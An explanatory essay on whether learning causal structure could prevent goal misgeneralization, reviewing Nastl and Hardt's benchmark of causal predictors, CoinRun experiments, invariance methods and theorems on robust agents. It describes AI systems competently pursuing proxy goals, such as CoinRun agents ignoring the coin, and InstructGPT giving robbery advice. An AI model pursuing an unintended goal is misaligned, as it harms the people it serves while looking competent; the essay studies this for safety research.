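# What the evidence on causal predictors implies for preventing goal misgeneralization

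## Goal misgeneralization and the argument from causal predictors

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward it received in training was correct. AI safety researchers study it because a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks. One proposal for preventing it is to get the system to learn the causal structure of its task, that is, which things bring about success and which merely tend to accompany it. The reasoning is that causal relations should hold when conditions change, while accidental associations may not.

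A result from ordinary prediction seems to count against the safety proposal. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models restricted to causes of an outcome with models that used every available input. The restricted models generalized no better on any of 16 tasks. Whether this result applies to the safety proposal is less clear than it seems, and most of the terms needed to decide come from work on prediction.

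### Causes, symptoms and shifts

One of the 16 tasks is to predict from a health survey whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes. The diagnosis is the target, Y, and the survey answers are the inputs or features, X. Nastl and Hardt count former smoking among the features that influence diabetes, and high blood pressure among those that diabetes influences. Suppose the survey also records age, which raises the risk of diabetes, and hair colour:

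```
former smoking ───► diabetes ───► high blood pressure
                       ▲
age ───────────────────┘
 └───► grey hair
```

Former smoking and age are causal features, and they are also causal parents of diabetes because their arrows point directly to it. High blood pressure is an anticausal feature because it is an effect of diabetes, the target. Grey hair predicts diabetes only because both depend on age.

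A spurious correlation is an association between an input and the target that does not come from the input causing the target, and that may break when conditions change. Grey hair and blood pressure are both examples. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for non-causal correlations that do change in the test data. The difference matters because a non-causal association can be relied on for prediction if it holds everywhere the model will be used.

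Some real features don't fit the diagram because they are both causes and effects of the target. A poor diet raises the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also gives people a reason to eat better. Nastl and Hardt put such features on a wider list of "arguably causal" ones. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, they label four causal, 17 arguably causal (including those four) and six anticausal.

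Ordinary training doesn't take into account which features cause the outcome. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the model f with the lowest average error on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is. If using blood pressure and grey hair lowers that average, the model will use them. Training on every available input produces an all-feature predictor, while training only on the features that somebody has judged to be causes produces a causal predictor.

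Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on later. Some shifts are fairly harmless. For example, people in a new region may be older, which changes the mix of inputs, P(X), but people who give the same answers still have the same risk as before. In a concept shift, the relation P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same answers imply a different risk. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats concept shift as the hardest kind because the usual corrections, such as reweighting the training data, assume that some part of the process has not changed.

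A shift can make a symptom useless for prediction without affecting a cause, as some invented figures show. Say 10% of people in the training region have diabetes, and high blood pressure affects 70% of them and 30% of everyone else. Someone with high blood pressure then has about a 21% chance of diabetes (7 in 34). In another region, doctors treat diabetics' blood pressure early, so only 30% of them have high blood pressure. The chance drops to 10%, the same as for anybody, so high blood pressure no longer helps predict diabetes. Nothing that leads to diabetes has changed, so a 60-year-old former smoker runs the same risk in both places. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) makes the general point that a symptom stops being usable for detection when the shift affects how the disease produces it.

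The relation between the causal parents and diabetes is invariant, meaning that it is the same in every environment considered. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that as long as the mechanism that produces the target stays fixed, the target's distribution given its parents should stay the same when the rest of the system changes. They also point out that a causal predictor can discard useful information. If the doctors had changed nothing, blood pressure would have stayed informative, but a causal predictor would not have used it.

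### What counts as goal misgeneralization

The standard illustration comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the platform video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They had learned a proxy goal, which in training leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal of getting the coin, but leads to different behaviour elsewhere.

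Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as the case where an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through the test environment, τ. The first is that an agent pursuing some reward function R produced the path. The path's probability is then p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), a sum over possible rewards weighted by their prior plausibility η(R). The second is that a "device", a fixed rule for acting without a goal, produced the path, and a similar sum over devices gives p_dev(τ). A policy (the agent's mapping from situations to actions) misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

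The paper tested the definition in a small grid maze. Under the definition, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For a policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The definition is hard to apply beyond toy mazes, as the paper acknowledges, because the computation soon becomes intractable and a useful prior over objectives is hard to write down.

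*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a looser definition that covers any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if quick tuning would make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but behaves consistently with another goal and not with the intended one. The capability requirement is an addition to the definition given by Langosco and colleagues. An agent that could not quickly learn to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place might meet their wording, but Shah and colleagues would class it as a failure of capability.

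Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the model to represent a goal internally, so it applies well beyond game-playing agents. They apply it to an image classifier whose training photographs of wolves all contained snow. The classifier learned to label pictures by whether they contained snow, which they interpret as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. If that interpretation is right, some failures of ordinary predictors are cases of goal misgeneralization, and evidence about predictors is relevant to preventing it.

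The failure is possible because the training data fit more than one goal. In a toy example from the same paper, an assistant infers Alice's tastes from her past flight bookings. Her true weights are −1 on cost, −5 on stops and −3 on night flights. The weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe somebody who enjoys expensive night flights, fit her bookings equally well, because she chose a direct flight over alternatives with a stop each time. The two sets of weights lead to different choices only when the assistant has to choose on cost or time of day.

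In a distinguishing situation, pursuing the proxy goal and pursuing the intended goal lead to different results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about such situations. It defines a game level as distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true return by more than a constant C. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are distinguishing. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that passes training and pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its average true return falls more than βC short of the best achievable. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds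 it depends on which solutions the learning algorithm is biased towards.

In a failure of capability, the agent's skills themselves fail to transfer. When Langosco and colleagues presented the work, their example was CoinRun with the contrast of the agent's image altered. The two kinds of failure can also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a model of reward. Improving the world model should make the agent more capable in new environments, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

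A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the incorrect specification in the first problem from the underspecified one in the second. Langosco and colleagues tell the two apart in practice by how the agent scores on its training reward. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well on it, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly.

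The test does not always show whether the fault lies in the feedback or in how the model generalized from it. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that because its training questions were mostly innocent, it learned to be informative regardless of harm. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system.

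### The argument and its two readings

The case against the causal proposal runs as follows.

1. The proposal relies on causal structure generalizing better than mere association.
2. On real benchmarks, causal predictors do not generalize better than all-feature predictors.
3. The benchmarks resemble the cases the proposal is for.
4. So the proposal loses its support.

Premise 1 fairly describes what its advocates say. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model find the true cause of its reward. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists invariant risk minimization, a training method meant to find such predictors, among the responses to distribution shift. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* holds that robust generalization is "much easier for agents with a causal model of their environment".

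But that last claim is about having a causal model, while premise 2 is about discarding inputs. A doctor who knows that diabetes raises blood pressure can still use blood pressure to help diagnose diabetes, and knows when to stop trusting it, whereas a causal predictor in the benchmark sense does not use blood pressure at all.

Strong numerical results support premise 2, and Nastl and Hardt interpret them cautiously. They do not dispute the theory, but they question how realistic its assumptions are for this kind of data. Machlanski and colleagues accept the scores but doubt that all the features labelled causal are causal. Most of the dispute, however, concerns premise 3 and an ambiguity in the conclusion.

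Premise 3 looks weak at first. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but not afterwards. For a predictor, that amounts to a concept shift in a non-causal feature. The benchmarks don't require such a shift. They contain whatever differences happen to exist between two groups of survey respondents or hospital patients, and high blood pressure may predict diabetes about equally well in both. If so, a model that ignores blood pressure loses useful information to guard against a shift that did not occur.

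A decent reply is that Langosco and colleagues chose the shift in CoinRun so that the proxy would fail, and Shah and colleagues admit that many of their examples were built to display the problem and are little evidence of how often it arises. If deployed systems mostly face ordinary shifts, the benchmarks are the better guide to how much causal features would help in a typical deployment. Defenders of the proposal can answer that they are worried about the rare case in which a capable system pursues its proxy and causes harm, rather than the typical deployment, and that an average over ordinary cases reveals little about the rare one. That seems right, but they still need evidence from the rare cases, and there is none in the benchmarks.

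The phrase "loses its support" could mean either that causal structure would not help against goal misgeneralization even in a system that had learned it, or that it would help but available methods cannot find it. For preventing goal misgeneralization, research on learning causal structure is worth continuing only in the second case, perhaps with tools that a fixed table of survey answers does not allow, such as moving the coin during training.

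For their benchmark experiments, Nastl and Hardt picked the causal features by hand, after consulting published research and a medical practitioner, so no algorithm had to discover them. Those features performed poorly, which is some evidence that knowing the causes does not help. Nastl and Hardt also ran algorithms that search for causes or for invariant relations. These did no better than the hand-picked features, which is evidence about such methods.

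But the lists are described as approximations of the true causal parents, limited to the variables each dataset recorded, so their failure does not show whether a system with the right causal structure would still generalize badly. Testing that would require a task whose true causes the experimenters know, and a distribution shift strong enough that the proxies no longer predict the outcome. CoinRun comes closer to this than any survey because its programmers wrote the reward and know exactly what produces it.

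## Why learning causes is expected to make behaviour robust

The expectation that a system which learns causes will cope when conditions change rests on two mathematical results. The older one, from statistics, is that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error of all possible predictors. The newer one is about agents and shows the converse, that an agent which copes with enough different changes must already have learned a causal model of its surroundings. Neither result deals with how an agent acquires its goal, which is the main difficulty in using them against goal misgeneralization.

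### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose the target Y equals some function of its causal parents plus random noise. In the form that Nastl and Hardt give, the guarantee is:

θ_causal = arg min_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

f_θ is a predictor with adjustable parameters θ, and ℓ measures its error, as in ERM. 𝒬 is a set of possible test environments, one for each way of fixing the features at chosen values from outside. E_Q is the average over environment Q, "sup" gives the largest average error across the environments, and "arg min" gives the parameters that make this largest error as small as possible. According to the formula, those are the causal parameters, which make the prediction depend on Y's parents in the same way that Y does.

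Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove for squared error that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error across shifts that fix the features' values. When a shift fixes the features at values a, a predictor f has an expected error of (f_causal(a) − f(a))² + Var(ε), where f_causal is the true mechanism and ε is the noise in the target. For the causal predictor the first term is zero, so its error is Var(ε) under every such shift. Any other predictor disagrees with the true mechanism at some values a, so its error is larger than Var(ε) under a shift to those values.

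These shifts are drastic. When something outside the system fixes the value of a symptom, the symptom stops carrying any information about the target, and a predictor can only lose by using it. Many real changes are milder, and then the causal predictor can be the worse choice. As an invented example, let Y = X + ε, where X is the only cause, and let a symptom Z = γY + η respond to Y with strength γ. X, ε and η are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If γ = 1 in training, ERM on both features arrives at the prediction ½X + ½Z, while the causal predictor is simply X. Their mean squared errors are:

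| Test condition | Causal predictor | All-feature predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1, as in training | 1 | 0.5 |
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| γ = 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| γ = −1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Z fixed at 10 | 1 | 26.25 |

The all-feature predictor has lower error than the causal predictor as long as γ stays between about 0.38 and 2.62. The guarantee applies to the conditions at the bottom of the table, where the all-feature predictor's error can grow without limit while the causal predictor's stays bounded. It doesn't cover how often those conditions occur. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

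The advantage can extend to the average case if environments differ enough. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) analyse a model much like the one above and let γ vary at random between environments. If γ averages zero, the causal predictor does at least as well on average as a predictor trained on all the features. If γ averages something else, they prove an advantage only for cases where γ varies enough between environments.

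*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) describes anchor regression, a compromise between predicting from causes only and predicting from all available variables. The method minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to a chosen strength. At one setting it is ordinary least-squares regression, and higher settings protect against stronger shifts, so the right setting depends on how large a shift one expects.

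The guarantee holds only if the features include all of the target's causal parents and the shift leaves the target's own mechanism unchanged. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) explains that hidden common causes and direct interventions on the target can each break the invariance. The right set of features also depends on which shifts are possible. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives cases where using every feature with a stable mechanism leads to a larger worst-case error than using only some of them. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that nobody can test the assumption about the new environment on the training data, and they doubt that any useful guarantee about unseen environments is possible without such an assumption.

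The condition on the target looks reasonable, at least for CoinRun, because touching the coin still earns the reward wherever the coin is.

### Using invariance to find causes

The guarantee applies only if someone knows the causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed a way to find them from data. Economists had known since the 1940s that causal parents have an invariant relation to the target. Peters and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, using invariance across environments as a clue to what the causes are.

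Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests, for each subset of the features, whether the target's distribution given that subset is the same in every environment. It keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. If the tests are valid at the 5% level and no environment acts directly on the target, the chance of keeping any feature that is not a causal parent of the target is at most 5%.

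Because the method is this cautious, it often finds little. Bühlmann reports an application to yeast, with measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 samples that each had one gene deleted. The method found eight significant causal links between genes, six of which proved right in held-out data. If all the environments are identical, the method finds nothing, because even the empty set of features passes the test.

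The same thing would happen in CoinRun's original levels. Suppose the features are "the agent is touching the coin" and "the agent is at the right-hand end", and the target is the reward. The coin is always at the end, so each feature alone predicts the reward equally well in every level. Each therefore passes the test on its own, and since no feature is common to both passing sets, the method returns no causes. That is the correct answer, because those levels can't show which feature causes the reward. Reinforcement learning can't return an empty result, because training produces a policy whether or not the data determine the goal.

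Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use invariance to make predictions that transfer well rather than to discover causes, and the two aims can call for different features. Among the feature subsets that pass the invariance test, they choose the one with the lowest validation error, even if it contains non-causal features. When all environments look alike, they use every feature, whereas invariant causal prediction would use none.

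Images pose a further problem because the causes aren't separate columns in a table. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) explains that invariant risk minimization was designed for such cases and searches for a transformation of the input that has an invariant relation to the target. Bing and colleagues prove that invariance alone cannot recover the hidden causal variables, because any invertible scrambling of them gives the same predictions if a final step undoes the scrambling. They add that this does no harm if robust prediction is the only aim. A network could therefore respond correctly to the coin without containing a variable that an observer would recognize as "coin".

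### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must know to perform well under many shifts. In their setting, the environment consists of chance variables, such as a patient's diseases and symptoms. The agent observes some of these and makes a decision, which a utility function scores. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

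The shifts they consider are local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others. Examples are fixing the variable, adding a constant to it or swapping true and false. A mixture of interventions applies each one with some probability. Richens and Everitt also make two assumptions about the task:

- The decision does not influence anything else that affects the utility. They call such tasks unmediated. Classification is one, because labelling a photograph doesn't alter what it shows.
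- No single policy is best in every environment. Otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about its surroundings.

Theorem 1 covers perfect agents. If we know the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions, we can work out the complete causal graph, and all its probabilities, for the variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. This holds for "almost all" tasks. The exceptions are finely balanced tasks, such as those where a variable affects the spread of the utility but never its average.

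Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect agents. If the agent's regret is at most δ under each shift, one can recover an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, though the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that anyone with the causal model can work out optimal policies for any utility function on the environment's variables, under any known change in how those variables arise. An approximate model with small errors gives policies with correspondingly small regret.

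The proof depends on finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent decides whether to treat patients it cannot examine. Its utility is 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. An observer knows this utility function and wants to find p, the chance that a patient is sick if everyone smokes.

Under the intervention "everyone smokes", treating beats not treating by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If p is 0.3, the difference is −0.4, so the agent doesn't treat. Under the intervention "everyone is sick", treating is better by 1. The observer mixes the two, applying the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The agent knows q but not which intervention took place. The advantage of treating is then q(2p − 1) + (1 − q), which is zero at q = 5/7 when p = 0.3. The observer sees the agent's decision switch at 5/7, sets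 the advantage to zero at that value of q, and solves for p to get 0.3.

Repeating this with "nobody smokes" gives a second probability, and if the two differ, smoking causes the disease. The full proof starts from the variables that directly affect the utility and goes back along each chain of causes, recovering one variable's probabilities at a time. An imperfect agent switches at slightly the wrong point, so its regret limits how accurate the recovered model can be.

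"Learned a causal model" here means that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent has a separate module for the model or reasons with it step by step. The model also includes symptoms, which a causal predictor would leave out. Richens and Everitt give an example of a variable that has no influence on the utility except through the agent's decision, but is useful because it indicates the state of another variable that does. Their agent has to know how the indicator relates to the cause.

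The theorems have several limits:

- They leave out sequential tasks such as CoinRun, where each action changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.
- The agent knows which shift has taken place. For Theorems 1 and 2 this is harmless, because an agent that copes with unknown shifts could also cope with known ones. Theorem 3 does need it. A causal model is enough for good decisions only if the agent also knows what has changed.
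- The required robustness covers local interventions on all the environment's variables, which is far more than anyone could test. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less of the model.
- The utility function is known and fixed. The observer uses it in the calculation, and no shift changes it.

They also point out that the theorems do not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit more than one causal structure, no agent can learn from them which one is right, however strong the incentive.

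### Sequential tasks

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and its policy depends on that goal. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

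One can then recover every transition probability P from the agent's policy, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, if an agent is at least half as likely as the best possible agent to achieve goals of depth 101, one can use its policy to estimate a transition probability of 50% to within 10 percentage points.

The proof again relies on finding a switching point. The agent must choose between two incompatible goals, which are to reach a certain state at most k times or more than k times out of many attempts at an action. Its first move commits it to one. If the true probability of reaching the state on each attempt is 0.3 and there are 100 attempts, a good agent changes its choice at a k of around 30.

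In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered their environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The main theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, and the paper proves that such an agent's policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they can only partly observe. This version also requires agents to be competent at far fewer goals.

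This fills part of the gap that the unmediated assumption left, but the resulting model is less causal because it predicts what follows an action and may not show which of two simultaneous features influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one. Goal misgeneralization typically shows up in new environments, so the earlier theorem is more relevant, even though its setting is less realistic.

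### From a causal model to a goal

Competence in training does not guarantee that an AI has learned the right causal model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly what each of two treatments does in its training environment. It then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. They construct two causal models that agree on everything observable in training. Under one, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time in the new patients and the second 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An AI that is perfect in training could have learned either model, and so could choose either treatment.

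Better causal learning could close that gap, for instance through training on data from patients who take the second drug. The AI's objective is the same under both models, and only its beliefs about the world differ. In goal misgeneralization, the objective may be wrong even when the beliefs are accurate.

By Theorem 3, one causal model can be used with any utility function. Two agents could therefore have the same perfect model of CoinRun while one pursues the coin and the other pursues the right-hand end of the level. Both could predict what every jump will do and what happens when they touch the coin. When the coin moves, the second agent still runs to the end, which is correct by its own objective. If it does this under every shift, it is as robust as the first agent but pursues the wrong goal.

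Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older problems. Planning means finding a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning means finding a goal from a policy and a model. Their theorem shows that a model can be recovered from a policy and a goal. In each case two of the three are needed to get the third, so a model alone does not determine what an agent will pursue.

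Measuring regret by the intended utility does not solve this problem, because assuming that an agent has low regret by that measure means assuming the success that the proposal is supposed to bring about. An agent that has low regret by that measure, even when the coin and the end of the level are far apart, is already not misgeneralizing in those levels.

A better answer is to have the system learn what causes the reward, as well as how the world works. In CoinRun, touching the coin produces the reward. A causal predictor of reward would therefore predict it wherever the coin was, and an agent that planned with those predictions would go to the coin. The minimax guarantee then applies to the prediction of reward, which is much closer to the goal.

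This version still depends on two things. Training has to include levels where the coin is not at the end, or the data will support both explanations of the reward. The agent also has to choose its actions by the predicted reward. An agent that has only learned which actions to take may not predict reward at all, and one that does might not act on the prediction.

### Who proposes causal learning, and in what form

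Restricting the inputs is the simplest form and the closest to the benchmark experiments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues propose it for transferring predictions to new environments, giving zero weight to every feature outside the invariant set. They don't present it as a safety measure, and they use the other features again once they have labelled examples from the new environment.

Proposals aimed at goal misgeneralization itself, such as the one by Langosco and colleagues, mostly involve training for invariance. This approach does not require listing the causes in advance, but the training environments have to vary enough to expose the proxies.

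Other researchers want explicit models of how the world works, some for robustness and some for safety. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a module that makes a learned world model's internal variables form a causal graph, and reports better generalization than models without it. Richens and colleagues cite safety proposals by Bengio, Dalrymple and others that need an accurate predictive model to verify that an AI's plans are safe, and other proposals for passive systems that only answer questions about the world. Richens and Everitt suggest extracting a causal model from a capable agent. People could then use it to apply formal definitions of harm and deception that require such a model. Bellot and colleagues also see world models as important for making AI systems predictable.

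Using a causal model to check plans avoids much of the difficulty of giving an agent the right goal. If the model correctly predicts that a plan will cause harm, people can reject the plan whatever goal produced it. The model still has to be accurate in the new situation, and somebody has to specify what counts as harm.

Nastl and Hardt's benchmarks covered the first two forms, but did not include any system that plans with an explicit causal model or uses one to check its plans.

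## How causal predictors performed on real benchmarks

In tests on real data so far, predictors have mostly not done better in new conditions when they used only the causes of their target, and algorithms have mostly failed to find those causes by themselves. Nastl and Hardt tested predictors with hand-picked features, and also tested whether algorithms could find the causes.

### Tasks and features

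Fourteen of the 16 tasks come from the benchmark in Gardner, Popović and Schmidt's *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). That benchmark includes only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models lose a statistically significant amount of accuracy under shift. Many of these losses are small, however, and on 11 of the 14 tasks the baseline model loses less than seven percentage points.

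Each task is a yes-or-no question, usually about a person. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some groups, or domains, and held out at least one other for testing. For income, for example, they held out New England and trained on the rest of the United States. For unemployment, they tested on people without a high school diploma, and for diabetes, they divided people by race.

A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. In the diabetes task, the four causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status (stress in a marriage seems to raise the risk). The "arguably causal" list adds features that are both causes and effects, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, the additions include obesity, exercise, alcohol and mental health. The anticausal features include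 high cholesterol, high blood pressure, heart disease, strokes and health insurance, which people have a reason to buy because of the cost of treating diabetes.

The share of features that the strict list keeps varies widely, from 5 of 7 for predicting lead in children's blood to 12 of 28 for food stamps and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in intensive care. A poor result in the last case is unsurprising, and the arguably causal list, with 1,445 features, is a fairer test.

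For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 or 23 kinds of model, depending on the task, and tried 50 settings of each. They chose the settings by accuracy on unseen people from the training domains, since a developer would not have data from the new domain. They then compared the models that no other model beat on both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. They trained 42,000 models for this comparison and another 460,000 to check the results.

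### Results for hand-picked features

On all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, up to error bars. Models that used the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as those that used the strict causal set on all 16. Some of these comparisons are close to ties. In the plots for diabetes and unemployment, the out-of-domain accuracies are all within about a percentage point of each other, whereas for income they range from roughly 60% to 80%.

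On 7 of the 16 tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the majority label. If 90% of patients survive, a model that always predicts survival is right 90% of the time without using its inputs. Such a model has not learned a stable relation that it could apply in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, on which a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%, and their findings held.

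Causal features usually did not make up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop between domains. Models using all features had a significantly smaller drop than models using only causal features on 7 of 16 tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where the model was predicting the majority label. Models using the arguably causal features were somewhat less accurate than models using all features, and their drop was indistinguishable on 15 of 16 tasks.

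The most surprising result came from anticausal features, which are effects of the target and the features that causal theory gives the strongest reason to exclude. On all five tasks that had them, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy. Used alone, they did no better in domain than always giving the same answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain.

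Nastl and Hardt checked whether a mistake in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed each causal feature in turn and added each left-out feature in turn to the arguably causal list. For 14 tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of the features, though the income task alone has about 8 million possible subsets. Almost none of the feature sets they tested beat the full set.

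The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly on the first attempt in an online learning tool. Some subsets of the features did better than the full set at new schools, and all of them left out which skill the question tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the test schools. The one feature that was better left out was nevertheless a cause, since the skill a question tests clearly influences whether a student gets it right.

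Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether each feature's relation to the target was stable before counting the feature as causal. They read the results as evidence that the assumptions behind causal generalization fail in these data, not as a test of whether causal predictors generalize better when the assumptions hold. This is a fair point about the theory, but it helps developers less because they can check stability only across the domains already in their training data.

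In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the strong shift that favoured causal features also had to affect the anticausal features and nothing else.

Nastl and Hardt do name real problems where causal modelling may help. In one, a model trained on hospital patients with pneumonia was meant to identify people who could safely stay at home. Asthmatic patients in the data were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that learned "asthma means low risk" would make accurate predictions for hospital patients, but it would be dangerous to send people home on that basis. This resembles goal misgeneralization more than a move to New England does, because acting on the prediction removes the treatment that made it true.

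### Training for invariance

Most proposals aimed at goal misgeneralization itself involve training for invariance, so results for such methods bear on them directly. The best known method is invariant risk minimization. It splits the predictor into a representation φ, which transforms the inputs, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from the result. As Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues describe it in *When Shift Happens* (2025), the method solves:

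min over φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ), where w must be an optimal classifier on φ in every training environment e

Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. The constraint is meant to remove unstable features. In the earlier two-region example, high blood pressure helped predict diabetes in only one region. If φ includes blood pressure, no single classifier is best in both regions, so φ has to drop it. φ can keep former smoking, because it carries the same risk in both.

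Nastl and Hardt cite work by Rosenfeld and colleagues that found major cases where the method fails. An invented example shows how it can fail when there are too few environments. Let Y = X + ε, where the cause X has variance 1 and the noise ε has variance 3. A symptom Z = γY + η responds to Y with strength γ, and its own noise η has variance 8. X, ε and η are independent with mean zero. In one training environment γ is 1, and in the other it is 2.

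The best linear prediction of Y from Z alone is then Z/3 in both environments, so the symptom satisfies the constraint. This predictor's mean squared error averages 2, while the causal predictor's is 3, so the method selects the symptom over the cause. If γ becomes −1 after deployment, the symptom-based predictor's error rises to 8 and the causal predictor's stays at 3. A third training environment with any other value of γ would have exposed the problem, because Z/3 would not have been the best prediction there. Some variation in training is therefore not always enough, because a proxy can look invariant by coincidence across a few environments.

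A related method, risk extrapolation, adds a penalty when the error varies between training environments. Nastl and Hardt tested both methods and three newer ones with similar aims on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. None of the five methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features on any of these tasks. Their scores mostly fell between those of models trained on the causal features and those of models trained on the arguably causal features.

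Nastl and Hardt offer two possible explanations for those scores. The methods may have found a representation much like the hand-picked causes, or they may simply predict poorly. If the first explanation is right, the methods partly did what they were designed to do, but using the causes didn't help. We can't tell from the accuracy scores which explanation is right.

Choosing the settings by in-domain accuracy may also put these methods at a disadvantage. One of the settings is the strength of the invariance penalty, and a strong penalty usually lowers in-domain accuracy, so this procedure tends to favour weak penalties. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

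Their benchmark, DomainBed, used three such rules, including one that looks at data from the test domain. They trained 45,900 neural networks on seven image datasets, using nine algorithms, including ERM and invariant risk minimization. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the state of the art. On PACS, a set of photographs, sketches and other pictures, ERM averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Part of that gain may come from the larger networks they used. They say that only one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, has domains that change how images relate to labels. The others mostly change what the images look like, so results on them provide little evidence about proxies that stop working.

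*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives theoretical reasons why a benchmark's usefulness for testing causal representations depends on its non-causal correlations.

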